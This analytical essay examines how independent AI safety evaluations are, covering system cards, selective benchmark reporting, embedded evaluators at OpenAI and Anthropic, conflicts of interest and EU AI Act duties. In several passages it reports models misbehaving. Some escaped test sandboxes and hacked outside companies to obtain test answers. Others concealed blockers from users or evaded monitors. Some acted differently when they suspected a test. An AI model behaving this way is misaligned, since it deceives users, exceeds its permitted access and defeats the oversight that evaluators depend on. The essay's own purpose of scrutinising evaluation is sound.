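A system card is also a company's account of its own product, so the company decides what counts as a limitation and can revise that later. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI updated it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model. If a test resembles the training exercises, a good score may show only that the model learned those exercises. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Journalists and customers who read the card before the update did not have these explanations.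 OpenAI's shorter overview describes the model even more favorably. It calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", a comparison with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers need the full card to find out how often the new model fails.

### Choosing what to report

In most companies that publish system cards, the same organisation picks the tests, runs them, interprets the results and earns money if the model is released. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that outsiders then can't distinguish a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. They have a position to defend, since they support a bill in the US Congress that would license outside verifiers, but the conflict of interest is real. A company can mislead readers without publishing any false numbers. Suppose it compares two equally good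 models on 20 tests, each as likely to favour one as the other. The new model will win at least five of the tests more than 99 percent of the time, and if the company publishes only five of those wins, the new model will look better on every published test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies often cite. The study analysed about two million contests involving 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The same companies also received more data from the site, which they could use to tune their models to voters' preferences. Google and OpenAI each received about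 a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent.

Trying 27 versions and keeping the best is ordinary product development if the best one really is better, but some of the difference between scores is luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average. Under the usual rating formula, a model with a 20-point lead is expected to win about 53 percent of contests instead of 50. This small advantage is enough to change the order of a close ranking, but it should shrink as visitors vote on the released version. The site's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit more versions. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

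Companies also leave out details that others need to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered nearly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 180 combinations of a model and a test, both the developer and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6 percent of the basic settings, such as the maximum answer length and how randomly the model chose words, while the developers reported none. Part of this gap may come from how the results were collected, because some evaluation software records its settings automatically, while a company's blog post does not.

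Outside evaluators, who supplied most of the results, also had a poor record. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, and for 0.8 percent on safety tests. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since Reuel and colleagues did not adjust for sampling error. Even so, a second tester might not get the same score as the first.

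### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when the index covered 13 companies. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies that year, so the drop does not by itself show that the same companies disclosed less. Without the two lowest-scoring companies, the 2025 average would still have been only about 45, so a few very low scores explain only part of the drop. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release.

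Scores varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. A private company can evidently disclose almost everything the index covers and stay in business. The scores do not show how well a company tests, because a developer could publish every detail of a weak test or keep the results of an excellent one to itself.

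Companies also choose which subjects to examine. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared coverage of subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions in 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 post-release evaluations. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not find out what only the developer knew, such as where its data came from or how it treated content moderators. Developers interviewed for the paper said they tended to put such disclosures aside unless customers or regulators wanted them.

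The pattern is almost reversed for catastrophic dangers, which OpenAI's system cards cover in long chapters. A company has strong reasons to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, because a disaster would threaten the business as well as the public. It has weaker commercial reasons to measure the model's electricity use or its mistakes about a small minority group.

### David Robinson's resignation

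David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and had been responsible for the public reports on the company's safety tests for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

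Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, calling OpenAI's culture broken. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought that rushing from one launch to the next left them unable to take enough care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

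OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

The reply lists improvements but does not really answer the complaint about pace. In the passages the press quoted, though, Robinson criticised how much care the company takes and did not accuse it of falsifying results. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier fits both accounts, because OpenAI's tests caught a bad model before release, but the company had already planned a launch date. Some readers distrusted Robinson's motives, and 爱范儿 quotes one who thought that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold. That might be useful to know, but it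 would not settle whether he is right about the launches.

Internal evaluators also depend on the company for their jobs. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that three OpenAI safety researchers had left. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers cannot be free to reveal every technical secret, but argued that the type of information mattered and that OpenAI had said too little about it. The reports do not connect the dismissals with Robinson's resignation. His essay is evidence about OpenAI, and other companies may work differently.

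### Results that companies had reasons to hide

Companies do publish bad news about their own models. In November 2026, the security news site Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, and counted how often they used files or login details from outside the sandbox.

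| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or login details |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The 39 percent is embarrassing, but publishing it beside 3.1 percent also makes the new model look good. (The difference between 3.3 and 3.1 percent is too small to mean much, since it would be two cases in 1,000 scenarios.) Anthropic also reported an unfavourable finding about the new model. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, 3.1 percent is too low an estimate for real use.

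OpenAI's disclosure that month is a clearer case, because the new models did worse than the old one in some tests. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the pair scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asks for a summary of five contracts could receive one that covers only four, with no warning. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced the problem, but this may not help people who use the models elsewhere. The system card, which covers these failures under the heading "Blocker Deception", also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses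 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Both companies have also disclosed accidents during their own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's security staff had also noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep the incident quiet. Anthropic then searched its old records and found that its own models had hacked three other companies some months before. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time. Freedman and Hadfield credit both companies for coming forward, and point out that if Anthropic had stayed silent, no independent institution would have found out.

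## How independent are the evaluators that companies let in?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development, long before outside testers would normally have received them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue that testing only the final version comes too late. A model that a company already uses internally could do damage before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. If the software that monitors for misbehaviour covers only four of a company's five internal tools, no test of the model will reveal the gap, but an outsider who can read the engineering documents and question the staff might find it.

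Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company, and are meant to see nearly as much as its own staff. Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument for it, but the very short testing periods that Charnock and colleagues documented support that argument.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies took up the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made similar calls. Companies that signed a White House accord also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

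### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

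Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Readers have to trust the evaluators about evidence that isn't published, so the evaluators' independence matters more than it would if all the evidence were public.

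Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information. A company with this power may be able to remove an evaluator's reasons for concluding that the risk is higher than the company thinks, even if it cannot block the conclusion itself.

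The Accenture arrangement raises different doubts. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. An Accenture team that found a serious fault in Claude would be damaging a product its colleagues sell. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to fund them.

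OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
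| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

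Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on OpenAI's premises with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

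Apollo Research accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If there are no logs and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest for outsiders to get.

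In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same article, Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak has direct knowledge because he was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he may also have a grievance, as one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

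OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Transluce's own description is enough to show that the access is not employee-like. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, is glad that the pilots exist, since OpenAI did not have to run them, but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

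### Five conditions and a standard

Several of these organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve that promotes independent testing. On 18 September the Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

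1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies get a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
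4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition would let a company pay an evaluator a fixed fee of any size, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The third has a wide exception for intellectual property, which a company can say covers almost anything about how it trains a model. The letter's signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who have an interest in companies embedding evaluators. Still, most of the conditions would restrict the evaluators or the companies, and the letter also asks for wider access for researchers who are not embedded.

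The signatories cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, as one way to turn such conditions into rules. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shareholdings and any evaluation staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Evaluators can use a checklist to record how far they met the standard, and Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

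### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how these conditions apply in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is about how much faster AI is making Anthropic's AI research. This matters because a company whose models increasingly build their successors may have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

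The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

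METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many tests.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
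| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The low end of the range would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls this very uncertain too. AP (2026) left out much of this uncertainty when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

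METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the Forum's third condition allows. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

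The table below compares the assessment with the Forum's conditions, next to Transluce's agreement with OpenAI.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment, but free use of models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and approves the staff |
| Different viewpoints | One of several evaluators | One of four assessors |
| Publication | Free to publish conclusions; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
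| Protection from retaliation | Can disclose redactions; Anthropic decides whether to invite METR again | Can take disputes to a board committee; OpenAI decides on further access |
| Access | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents |

Transluce's agreement is stricter than METR's in one way but better in another, because OpenAI's board committee on safety and security will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This doesn't help the public, but the committee has authority over OpenAI's management.

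### Access and evidence

METR's access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

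Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its best guess, but it made a borderline result sound clear, since no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

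In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic then supplied further evidence: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Evaluators are most open to persuasion, for good reasons or bad, after they talk to the company. METR published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed at that stage.

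These disagreements are decent evidence that METR judges for itself, but weaker evidence that its judgements are correct. An evaluator with full access may still misread what it sees. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

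The acceleration assessment is hard to repeat. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Readers most need to see the evidence when it is this ambiguous. A second team with the same data might have arrived at 1.4, but outsiders can't check this unless Anthropic invites them to.

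The UNICC auditors of Apertus were much less independent than METR, but readers can check their conclusions against the results they published. Readers can't do that for most of METR's work on Anthropic, so they have to take more of it on trust.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November, looked at what happened after third parties reported problems. Stephen Casper, lead author of the earlier paper on black-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. They sorted the findings in stages.

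| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate company response on record | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

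Eighty-six percent of the significant findings had no documented company response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixes a fault quietly, or fixes it and takes the credit, counts the same as one that does nothing. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, instead of the 14 percent on record. They have some honest reasons for silence, because describing a new filter in detail can help people get around it. On the other hand, a public response could describe a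 change that the company had planned anyway.

The study does establish that the public usually cannot tell whether an evaluation made any difference. This is a serious gap in accountability, even if companies behave better than the record suggests. In many cases, companies could easily disclose what they changed because of an evaluation, as OpenAI did when it credited outside reviewers with a change to its gpt-oss tests. Casper also signed the Forum's letter and, with his co-authors, recommends formal mechanisms for response and follow-up like those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. He therefore had a view before the results, but the criteria for significant risk were fixed beforehand and the count does not depend on the recommendation.

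### Shared funders and future jobs

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the Forum, doubts that its members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces their funding and their staff's careers. Many of the groups grew with grants from charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. Some of the billionaires behind those charities also invested in AI companies. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity in this network. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

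Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity funded by their investors paid for the groups that inspected them. The test in METR's own policy on conflicts is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, and he thinks many would.

Shared funding gives someone an opportunity to influence an evaluation, but it doesn't show that anyone did. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests that METR doesn't simply protect the company. Former employees also know where a company keeps its records and which questions to ask, and excluding them all would leave few people able to do the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that individuals may have sold their shares or changed their minds, but he objects to the structure and to how it looks to the public, whose trust embedded evaluation is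 supposed to earn.

Funders may have more influence over which questions evaluators ask than over how they answer them. Donors who fear catastrophe will tend to support groups that look for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's four pilots fit that pattern, since they all concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is about bias, privacy or working conditions. These may be the right priorities, but Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks, would presumably choose different ones.

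After that post, people involved in the Forum replied by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1, which did not reassure him. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, reviews the 19-page standard and identifies several gaps.

The clearest gap concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month can answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer to the checklist question was still no. Bak-Coleman found this case in METR's own disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed a conflict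 that many people would consider worse than a past job.

AEF-1 also forbids developers from controlling their evaluators. It doesn't expressly forbid control by a developer's rivals, although evaluators must disclose a rival's shareholding. This could matter at OpenAI, where Goodfire is now an embedded assessor, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire or even that it still holds the stake. Mowshowitz also notes a tie to OpenAI itself, citing a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule that could help. They let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

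Other gaps concern relatives, friends and donors' holdings. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves the company and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father, who also invested in the company. Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1's checklist as having no specific question that would catch this. Adding a look-back period and a question about job discussions would easily close some of the gaps. OpenAI already lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its pilots.

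Disclosure forms cannot fix his last problem, the hope of being invited back. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and the companies have given it access and tokens. It could survive without the tokens, but without access it would have little to say about what happens inside those companies. An evaluator choosing between "the company's claim is misleading" and "the company's claim could be clearer" may think the second is wiser even if nobody has made a threat, and may sincerely believe it is fairer. A group evaluating Apertus does not face this pressure because it can download the model.

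### An evaluator paid by the state

A government institute does not need money from companies or donors. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

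The institute also published the facts that make the result less alarming. The models' safeguards were off, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. A real attacker would often face harder conditions. Even so, the network had no planted weakness, and the models did original security research to get in.

This is a good example of a state body publishing bad news about a private developer's products, but it is a limited test of the institute's independence. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, and the institute said its result supported that rating. A result that contradicted the company just before a launch would be a harder test. Public funding means the institute doesn't rely on developers for money, but it still relies on them for versions of the models with the safeguards switched off.

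### When the audited firm no longer chooses its auditor

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator.

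The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system, in which:

- the plant got an auditor by random assignment;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many false readings were just below the legal limit. The new system changed the auditors' incentives but not the pollution rules. Under it, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average.

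The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Paying auditors from a central fund might have little effect if the plants still chose them, or if nobody repeated the measurements. This matters for AI because METR and Transluce already refuse payment for their embedded work, but companies still choose the evaluators and control their access. Proposals to pay evaluators from pooled funds would copy the Gujarat system's central fund but not its random assignment or repeated checks.

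The auditors in Gujarat also had a simpler job. They measured dust in a chimney against a legal limit, and a second technician could measure the same chimney a few days later. An AI evaluator has to decide what to measure, often against a threshold that the company wrote, and there may be only a handful of qualified organisations to assign at random. With METR or Apollo Research, the main danger is probably a reluctance to press an awkward question, rather than the invention of results that was common in Gujarat. Such reluctance is also harder to detect than invented results.

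Repeated checks seem the easiest part of public evaluation for private developers to adopt. A company could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, examine a random sample of the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. The company's secrets would remain confidential. Knowing that another expert might check the same files would give the first evaluator a reason to be candid, even if they hoped to be invited back.

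The effect on pollution may be harder to reproduce. The auditors reported to a regulator that could fine a plant, cut off its water and electricity, or close it. Transluce will report its full findings to a committee of OpenAI's board, which is part of the organisation being assessed.

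## What do laws and official agreements require of each kind of developer?

Since August 2026, the AI Act has given the European Commission powers over AI developers comparable to those of the regulator in Gujarat, which could close a factory based on an auditor's report. The Act's duties depend on a model's size and openness, regardless of who owns it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a "provider" can be a company, a person or a public authority, inside or outside the EU, and that giving a model away counts as putting it on the market. EPFL and ETH Zurich are therefore providers in the same sense as OpenAI.

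### Duties under the AI Act

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. Both sizes of Apertus exceed that training threshold.

The table follows the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) and the text of the Act.

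| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
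| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To count as free and open-source under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and its weights and information about its architecture and use must be public. The training data does not have to be public, so a company that meets these conditions but keeps its data and training code private gets the same relief as the Swiss team, which published both.

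Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and include the results. Under the relief, the Apertus team does not have to give the authorities this document, though it published its results anyway. OpenAI must give it to the regulator on request, but the public has no right to see it.

### Which side of the line Apertus falls on

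The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token counts about two for running the text through the model and four for working out how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus this gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24,

or 63 percent of the threshold. The smaller model comes to about 7.2 × 10^23. By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, comes to at least 3.6 × 10^25. Its weights are public too, but that does not exempt it from the duties in the last two rows of the table.

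Apertus is not very far below the threshold. Further training of the same model counts towards the total, so another 8.8 trillion tokens would take the 70-billion-parameter version over it. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, reaching the threshold would take roughly $19 million of computing. A well-funded public project could cross it and would then have to run the same tests as OpenAI. Models above the threshold are only presumed to pose systemic risk, and their providers can argue that they don't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

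For now, the duty to evaluate falls mainly on large private developers. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since their models are the most capable, but it does little to address bias or invented facts in smaller models. For example, the Act did not require anyone to run the tests in which the World Bank assistant built on Apertus attributed Comoros's money to Madagascar.

### What the Code of Practice asks

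The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but lets their own staff do the work. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to use qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

A company can skip the outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when its new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, so a small, cheap variant might qualify but a more capable flagship should not. The second is when the company looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty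 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception looks easier to abuse, because the company runs the search and judges the applicants.

Signatories of the Code also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning if it has any, and to a version with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. This promise is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, but it protects only the evaluators a company accepts. The Code defines access loosely, a gap that Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels are meant to fill.

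OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

### The Commission's own evaluations

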